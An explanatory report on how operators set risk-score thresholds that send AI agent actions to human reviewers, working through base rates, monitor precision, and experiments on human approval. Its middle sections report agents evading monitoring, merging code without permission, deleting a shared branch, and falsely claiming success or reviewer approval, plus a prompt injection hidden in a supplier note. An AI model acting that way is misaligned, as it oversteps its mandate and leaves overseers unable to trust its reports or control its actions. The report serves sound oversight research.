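# Setting escalation thresholds so human reviewers of AI agent actions are not overwhelmed

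## What is an escalation threshold?

An escalation threshold is the risk score above which an AI agent's action goes to a person for a decision. Software scores each action by how dangerous it looks, and actions that score below the threshold run unattended. Operators need a rule like this because agents take far more actions than people could review, and a few of those actions can do serious damage, such as deleting a live database or publishing a password. Card-payment companies have long sorted transactions similarly, by fraud score.

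### Agents, actions and risk scores

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back, so it is a natural place for a checkpoint where an action can wait for approval.

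For most purposes, an action is one tool call, such as a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), edit a file, make a payment or send an email. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system for intercepting these calls and lists ten named types of action, including file deletion, network requests and access to credentials, plus an eleventh for anything else.

It can be hard to decide what counts as one action, because an agent can wrap a dangerous step in a harmless-looking one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent Claude Code has a checker that treats a chain of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker evaluates what the script would do. A harder problem is that a threshold on single actions misses how they build up into longer sequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent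 autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own analysis, which examined close to a million tool calls one at a time because the researchers had no reliable way to link customers' calls into sessions.

The software that does the scoring is a monitor. It may be a set of fixed rules, a trained classifier, a second language model, or some mixture. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used fixed rules for the clear cases and had a language model rate the rest from 0 to 100. As for what should go into the score, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things:

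- the type of action (reading is milder than deleting or transferring)
- the resource it touches, such as a production system or regulated data
- the context, above all whether untrusted text has influenced the agent
- the chain of delegation through which the agent got its authority
- any departure from the agent's usual behaviour, for instance in volume or destination

Risk scores from different systems can measure different things. Anthropic's researchers had a model rate the severity of tool calls from 1 to 10, based on how much harm could follow if something went wrong. Anthropic treats these ratings as good for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. A probability is more useful for setting thresholds. A risk score can serve as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of all actions that score 0.3 turn out to be dangerous. A language model's raw scores may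 not be calibrated. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of robots that take spoken-style instructions, produced calibrated scores by sampling the model's answer ten times, combining the vote with separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and fitting the combination to labelled examples.

### Two thresholds and the band between them

An operator with a calibrated score can set two thresholds. Actions that score below the lower threshold run without review. The monitor automatically blocks actions that score above the upper threshold. Actions in between form the review band and go to a person.

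This framework comes from three-way decision theory, in which one can accept, reject, or defer until more information arrives. Derner applies it to a robot that can execute an instruction, refuse it, or ask about it, and derives the thresholds from the loss assigned to each kind of error. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, then with the losses he assigns, the robot should execute it when the chance that it is unsafe is under about 5%, refuse when the chance is over 60%, and ask in between. The table starts from those two values and changes one threshold at a time.

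| Setting | Runs without review | A person decides | Monitor blocks | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.60 | above 0.60 | |
| Lower threshold down to 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.60 | above 0.60 | The reviewer gains actions that used to run unseen |
| Lower threshold up to 0.20 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.60 | above 0.60 | Actions leave the reviewer's queue and run |
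| Upper threshold up to 0.90 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.90 | above 0.90 | The reviewer gains actions that the monitor used to block |
| Upper threshold down to 0.30 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.30 | above 0.30 | Actions leave the reviewer's queue and the monitor blocks them |

Raising the upper threshold and lowering the lower one both widen the band of actions sent to human reviewers, but they have different effects. Raising the upper threshold lets reviewers approve legitimate actions that the monitor would have blocked, but a tired reviewer may also approve a dangerous one. Lowering the lower threshold sends reviewers dangerous actions that would otherwise have run, along with many harmless ones. Most agent actions are low-risk, so scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, and lowering the lower threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 may well add more work than raising the upper one from 0.60 to 0.90.

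Existing systems set very different thresholds. The payments company Stripe scores each card payment from 0 to 99. By default, it blocks payments scoring 75 or more and marks those scoring 65 to 74 as elevated risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Elevated-risk payments go through but can also enter a queue for manual review. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) audits the flow of information through agents. It uses a small model that can allow an action at a risk of up to 0.20 and block one from 0.75, provided that its reported uncertainty is also low. Other outcomes include deferring to a human.

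Some designs have only one threshold. Turan's guard lets an action run if it scores below the threshold and sends everything else to a person, which is equivalent to setting the upper threshold at the top of the scale. Claude Code's auto mode is nearly the reverse, because its classifier either allows or blocks an action, leaving almost no band between the two thresholds. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most operators will also want some fixed rules that no score can override, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside address.

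The word "escalation" is used in two senses. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, an escalation is a request to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area in which the agent normally works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting in which a second AI agent acts as a monitor and answers eligible requests in place of the user. In the stricter sense, escalation means sending an action to a person, before or after it runs, and only this kind uses human attention.

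### Counting right and wrong flags

A flag is a monitor's signal that an action may be dangerous, whether or not a person sees it. Every action falls into one of four groups: true flags (dangerous and flagged), false flags (harmless but flagged), misses (dangerous but not flagged), and correct passes (harmless and not flagged). The usual measures are ratios of the number of actions in each group.

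| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Base rate | dangerous actions ÷ all actions |
| False-positive rate | false flags ÷ all harmless actions |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all dangerous actions |
| Precision | true flags ÷ all flags |
| Catch rate | dangerous actions that the reviewer stops ÷ dangerous actions put before the reviewer |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that are flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which can be much higher when dangerous actions are rare. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, reflects the reviewer's experience because it measures how often an item in the queue is worth reviewing.

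For a given monitor, lowering the false-positive rate tends to raise the miss rate. Claude Code's classifier, for example, uses a quick filter that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower check, with written-out reasoning, of whatever the filter flags. In the tests that Anthropic describes, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in real traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 actions.

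The catch rate is the share of flagged dangerous actions that the human reviewer stops, and it can't be worked out from the monitor's figures. If every flag goes to a person, the share of all dangerous actions stopped is (1 − miss rate) × catch rate. For example, if a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and the reviewer catches half of those they see, 45% are stopped. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 50%.

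All these figures depend on someone being able to tell which actions are dangerous, and the command alone is often not enough to judge that. One Claude Code user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same deletion would have been fine if the user had asked for it. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Real people might agree more or less than that, but an operator has to decide whose judgement counts as correct before any miss rate means much.

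### Before or after the action, and by whom

Requiring approval before an action runs can prevent the harm, but the agent has to wait, at least on that part of its task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval gates before irreversible steps such as emails, deletions and purchases. For long tasks, it recommends a looser arrangement in which the agent pauses, notifies someone and resumes once they approve.

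Reviewing an action afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but the reviewer can only repair any harm, and how well that works depends on the action. Version control keeps every earlier state of a project's files, so a programmer can undo a bad edit in minutes. For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project without calling the classifier. A payment in Stripe's queue has typically gone through already, so the reviewer can refund it but not prevent it, unless the merchant has only placed a hold on the money and collects it later, as Stripe's *Review payments* explains. Nobody can recall an email or a leaked password, but a late reviewer can still limit the damage by changing the password or cutting off the agent's access before it repeats the mistake. Anthropic's researchers estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls they sampled were irreversible, which suggests that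 a late check would still be useful for most agent traffic.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In a coding tool, the reviewer is usually the user, who knows better than anyone what they asked for but is also busy with something else. Permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic, and users approve 97% of them. A user who stops approving each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it, but this only prevents actions it has not yet taken.

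A staffed review team's job is to check the agent's actions. An operator can limit the team's workload, train it and test it, none of which is easy with a user who just wants the task finished. But the team doesn't know what the user had in mind, and its queue can delay good work as well as bad. It can prevent as much as the user can if it reviews actions beforehand and understands what it is looking at, but reviewing them afterwards depends on powers it may not have. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have authority to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions, because otherwise they can approve but not meaningfully intervene.

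### One reviewer and 10,000 actions

A hypothetical example with round numbers illustrates the trade-off. A company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, which include editing code, moving data between systems and writing to customers. Ten of these actions are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%, and the company employs one person to review what the monitor escalates.

A reviewer with eight hours to check all 10,000 actions has just under three seconds for each, too little to read most commands, let alone work out what they would do. A band of 1,000 actions allows 29 seconds each, and a band of 100 allows nearly five minutes. But the narrower band includes a dangerous action only if the monitor scored it high enough. Dangerous actions with lower scores run without review.

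Turan describes the same problem as a choice between two guards, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. The second could be less safe if its reviewer has stopped paying close attention after three hundred routine approvals, before the dangerous request arrives. Widening the band in the invented company might bring the reviewer nine of the ten dangerous actions instead of seven, along with several hundred more harmless ones. The reviewer would then give the original seven a fraction of the attention they got before.

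## How rare are dangerous actions, and how many false flags follow?

The invented company's figure of ten dangerous actions a day is a round number. No one has published a reliable figure for how often real agents do something dangerous. Existing counts differ by a factor of a hundred or more, in large part because they measure different things.

### Irreversible, flagged and dangerous

Anthropic judged 0.8% of tool calls irreversible in a sample of 998,481, the largest sample of single actions. At that rate the invented company would see 80 irreversible actions a day, and most would be things somebody wanted done, such as sending an email to a customer, which is Anthropic's own example. Plenty of dangerous actions are also reversible. If an agent switches off the logging on a production server, an engineer who notices can switch it back on in a minute. So the 0.8% is neither an estimate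 of the base rate of dangerous actions nor an upper limit on it. Anthropic also could not separate real work from tests, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were evaluations.

A flag rate is different again, because it depends on the monitor and its threshold. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads each of its staff's coding-agent sessions after it ends. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one per 10,000 sessions. No real session reached the highest level. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour, so the rate of genuine ones is lower. But the monitor will also have missed some sessions it should have flagged, and OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how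 many.

OpenAI has since described a more elaborate system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), with four automated layers before the human response. The first layer uses probes that read the model's internal activity. If each layer discards some of what the previous one flagged, the number of cases that reach people is a poor estimate of how many sessions initially looked suspicious.

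Rates are much higher when researchers search for particular kinds of misbehaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them and severe overstatement of success in around 2%. Some agents had merged code into a project's main branch without permission, and others had falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Each rate is at least 200 times OpenAI's alert rate, though some of the gap must come from differences in definition. For example, one agent in Zhang's study said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them, which is bad behaviour but probably wouldn't need urgent escalation.

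These are rates per session, but setting a threshold for actions requires a rate per action. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for AI agents at Uber and a benchmark based on the company's experience. The benchmark's tasks average 28.5 tool calls. If real sessions are about that long and each bad session contains one bad action, Zhang's 2% becomes about 7 actions in 10,000, and OpenAI's one session in 10,000 becomes about 4 actions in a million.

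One direct count of actions falls at the top of that range. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, of which 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox and 7 were denied by the reviewing agent. A denied action was not necessarily dangerous, and the ratios depend on how an operator sets up the sandbox. Even so, the invented company's base rate of 10 in 10,000 seems fairly high, and the arithmetic below shows that a high base rate makes the monitor look better.

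Safety benchmarks can't show how rare dangerous actions are, because their tasks are chosen to bring out harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks that they could complete in a harmful way. The agents completed over 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing harm. The result is worrying, but it doesn't show how often agents face such situations in everyday work.

### From error rates to precision

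An operator who knows the base rate, the false-positive rate and the miss rate can work out precision by counting:

1. Multiply the number of actions by the base rate to get the number of dangerous actions. In the invented company this is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, which leaves 9,990 harmless ones.
2. Multiply the dangerous actions by (1 − miss rate) to get the true flags.
3. Multiply the harmless actions by the false-positive rate to get the false flags.
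4. Divide the true flags by all the flags.

The total number of actions cancels out, and what remains is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

precision = (base rate × (1 − miss rate)) ÷ (base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that an action in the invented company is dangerous are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-positive rate, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a dangerous action than a harmless one. If the multiplier is well below 999, most flags will be false.

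Anthropic's published error rates for Claude Code's classifier are realistic values to use. The table applies them to the invented company as if every flag went to the reviewer, although in Claude Code most do not.

| | Quick first stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False flags a day | 849 | 40 |
| True flags a day | 9.3 | 8.3 |
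| Multiplier on the odds | 11 | 208 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |
| Reviewer's time per flag in an eight-hour day | 34 seconds | 10 minutes |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about five flags in six are false. The slower second stage spares the reviewer about 809 false flags a day, but it also lets about one more dangerous action a day run without anyone seeing it.

The false positive rate is more certain than the miss rate. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which puts the rate for that traffic between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, about nine of which were missed, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 30%. Across that range, precision would stay between 15% and 19%, but the number of dangerous actions getting past the monitor would vary from one to three a day.

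The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, and its two stages together missed only 5.7%. The real cases were harder because they depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A company whose agents' mistakes mostly involve consent should expect a miss rate closer to 17% than to 6%.

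### If the base rate is wrong

Nobody knows the base rate well, so we also consider rates ten times higher and ten times lower, keeping the error rates the same.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | False flags, both stages | True flags, both stages | Precision, both stages | Precision, first stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 68% | 10% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 2% | 0.1% |

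The same software can be right about two flags in three or only one in fifty, depending on how often the agents it watches take dangerous actions. The number of false flags barely changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless in every row. If a better model cuts dangerous actions from ten a day to one, the company is much safer, but the reviewer still gets 40 false flags a day and sees a correct one less than once a day.

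To keep precision at 50%, the false-positive rate has to fall along with the base rate. The invented company, whose monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions, would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, a fifth of what Anthropic measured. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, it would need a rate of 0.008%, or one false flag for every 12,000 harmless actions. Lowering the miss rate helps much less. A monitor that caught all ten dangerous actions but had the same 0.4% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 20%.

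### The same problem in computer security

The same arithmetic applies to detecting intrusions in computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a hypothetical site with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were signs of an attack. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

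The fallacy in his title is the habit of ignoring the base rate. He illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, but most people guess far higher. An operator who reads "0.4% false positives" and assumes that nearly all the flagged actions are dangerous makes the same mistake.

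Axelsson also calculated how often the absence of an alarm is correct, and it almost always is, however poor the detector. In the invented company, 99.98% of the actions that the two-stage classifier leaves unflagged are harmless, but so are 99.9% of all actions. A low rate of harmful actions among the unflagged ones is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works.

He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more logs without a matching increase in intruders. Agents are somewhat different because their dangerous actions come from the same source as their harmless ones. Doubling the amount of agent work should therefore roughly double both and leave the base rate unchanged. Precision would hold steady, but the reviewer would have twice as many flags to review.

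One objection to Axelsson is that he assumed his numbers. Later measurements suggest he was, if anything, optimistic. In 2024, Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. One monitoring tool there raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, nearly 25,000 a day. The researchers sorted them by cause:

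| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger (the rule matched correctly, but the activity was legitimate) | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

How many of these alerts are false depends on what a team wants from an alert. A hostile scan that the firewall has already blocked is a correct detection, but nobody needs to look at it. If only successful attacks merit an alert, 99.99% of the alerts were distractions, but if failed attacks merit one too, the share falls to at least 49%. Operators of AI agents will also have to decide whether blocked attempts merit an alert, such as when an agent tries to read a password file and the sandbox prevents it.

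Even the 0.01% overstates how often a new attack appeared, because a single hijacked database server produced 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. Two other attacks produced the rest. Automatic blocking handled 45% of all alerts, which still left almost 13,800 a day for a team of nine. The tool also raised no alert for four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The network was unusually open to outside researchers, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a typical company's mix of alerts would probably look different.

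Figures from ordinary companies are patchier. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts from a single tool in one enterprise, during a week that included a staged attack. It also cites security centres that had started adding up the warning signs for each user or machine and alerting staff only when the total was high. One centre reported that its "false positive rate" fell from 78% to 48%. This almost certainly means the share of alerts that were false, since no usable detector flags 78% of all harmless activity. Uetz and colleagues call these reports anecdotal, but if this one is accurate, nearly half of the centre's alerts were still false after the change.

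### Why good test results don't carry over

Language models can now do some of the sorting, but tests in which attacks are common can overstate how precise they would be in use. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that investigates each security alert and decides whether to dismiss it or pass it to an analyst. On 1,247 alerts from a replayed attack, the system missed 3.1% of those related to the attack and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Its precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real, was about 95%. However, 18% of the test alerts were attack-related, compared with 0.01% at the centre in Illinois. If both error rates stayed the same at the Illinois base rate, precision would fall to under 1%.

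The error rates might not stay the same either, because attacks are rarely as easy to separate from harmless activity in real traffic as they were in the test. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts in the test and never fired on harmless activity. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack-related alerts with no false escalations.

On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built, where 14% of tasks were malicious, Uber's system for monitoring AI agents caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false flags on 260 harmless tasks. In deployment, where the system covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, analysts judged 49% of the sessions in their review queue to be false positives. Another 17% were correct detections of activity that was not malicious, mostly by the company's own security testers, and only 34% were real problems. Li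 and colleagues explain that many of the false positives were complicated but innocent sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase, which the system escalated as a precaution.

These results are compatible because finding no false flags in 260 harmless tasks doesn't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 1.1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce over 100 false flags each day. To show that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless examples with no false flags.

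Rates that low are achievable for some dangers. Uber also installed a simple text filter that checks users' messages for passwords and access keys before they reach an agent. Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different credentials and was wrong about 6 of them, a precision of 97%. Leaked credentials were rare in that traffic, but they have recognisable patterns, so the filter could catch them while flagging little else. Li and colleagues found that such filters fail when the danger depends on context or on what a tool does.

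## How well do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

A flag prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the danger and refuses the action. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, most people approved a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command did not run even if they did.

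The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
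| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the ones it missed. That 5% is only six commands, but it suggests that people and classifiers tend to miss the same ones. This would weaken any design that relies on people to catch what the monitor misses.

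Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random, and if it didn't, the later group may contain more people who rush through prompts. Fatigue probably explains at least some of the drop, but it can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because about five in six of the early testers also approved the command.

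### What the experiment can show

The testers worked in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, and real dangerous actions are often less obvious than these were. The experiment shows that permission prompts can fail badly, but it's hard to say which of these effects is stronger, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate in any particular company.

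Because each session contained only one dangerous command, the experiment also can't show whether about one tester in seven read every prompt or every tester read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, it makes sense for an operator to find the careful people and give them the job. In the second, adding a second independent reviewer would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 25%.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 14% of all prompts at random would refuse as many dangerous commands as the average tester did. The testers probably weren't refusing at random, because Claude Code users refuse only 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one.

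Anthropic had a stake in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, readily accepted that people asked to approve every few steps will not keep a system safe. He also noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

There is also some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions.

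### Smaller experiments with higher catch rates

People did considerably better in a study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

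With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That share fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. Participants approved 24% with the best interface, which had the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in one place, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. Participants also took longer when they had more to read, with a median of 33 seconds per decision for the best interface and 16 for the conventional prompt.

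Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the best interface. An operator needs to measure both rates, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous action but also stop all useful work.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the overreach was fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Only seven let the assistant announce publicly that the user was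 travelling.

Yan also tested two designs in which people were asked about fewer actions, and neither made them more careful. When a model handled the routine actions and left ten for the user, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they decided on all 18. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions it asked about. So cutting prompts may not be enough to raise the catch rate, at least when there are few to begin with.

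Checking finished work is a related task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error. Participants were warned that the automated checks covered only basic functions, and they fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39%) that passed those checks. They fixed half of these errors when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one in 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the error. The numbers are small, but any alertness after a visible failure may not last long.

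| Experiment | Bad items shown | Share caught | Harmless items approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 6 of 12 | 76% | 86% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 94% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden errors | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% | not applicable |

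The catch rate was lowest in the experiment where bad items were rarest. This fits the known tendency of people to miss targets more often when they are rare, but the experiments also differed in participants, session length and kind of danger, so the table isn't enough to determine how much of the gap is due to rarity.

At the invented company, Anthropic's two-stage classifier would send the reviewer about 48 actions a day, eight of them dangerous. A reviewer who caught 60% of the dangerous ones would stop about five of the ten dangerous actions that the agents take each day, while one who caught 13.6% would stop about one. This queue's mix of dangerous and harmless actions is closer to that of Yan's simulated day than to that of a long session of routine prompts, which gives some reason to hope for the higher figure. But the reviewer would have to sustain that rate every working day, and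 none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic report. Many users probably approve requests without examining them, but the approval rate is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly all requests are harmless.

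The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − (base rate × catch rate) − ((1 − base rate) × share of harmless requests refused)

When dangerous actions are rare, a reviewer's approval rate barely depends on how many of them the reviewer catches. Suppose the invented company asked its reviewer to approve all 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer never refused a harmless one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the actions, one who caught dangerous actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would approve 99.99%, and one who approved everything without looking would approve 100%.

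By this reckoning, a 97% approval rate is surprisingly low. A 3% refusal rate would mean 300 refusals a day, 30 times the number of dangerous actions. Claude Code doesn't ask about every action, so dangerous ones should make up a larger share of its prompts. But most refusals probably still have another cause, such as the user wanting the agent to try a different approach. The AI reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, which doesn't suffer from fatigue, approved 99% of requests.

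Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they don't approve whatever appears on the screen. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans than at single commands. That may be right, but there are many reasons to reject a plan that are unrelated to danger. A user might think it too complicated or too slow, or realise that the request was unclear. Users would therefore reject more plans than commands even if they read both equally closely.

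It may still be better for people to focus on plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, by nearly as much.

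The approval rate covers only the prompts that users have kept, so the settings they choose are more revealing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules cover any script in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Skipping prompts isn't necessarily careless, because some of these users work in a sandbox where mistakes do little harm.

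*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and links 105 of them to weaknesses in user review. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do. The reports aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

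### Telling careful review from clicking through

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them items known to be dangerous. The experiments did this, and an operator can do it by planting test items in the queue. Without such a test, an operator can check whether reviewers treat risky requests differently from routine ones. A reviewer who approves file reads at a glance but studies every deletion is using their time sensibly, even if they approve 99% of requests overall.

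Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 48% said they generally read requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

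Developers review some agent actions more closely than others, but some developers often approve even sensitive actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Access to the internet or outside tools got the least scrutiny, with 36% saying they often approved it without close review, but 21% said the same about letting an agent read passwords or other sensitive files. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven types without close review.

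Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action with little or no review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests it isn't just because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more requests. These figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably understate how much reviewing they skip.

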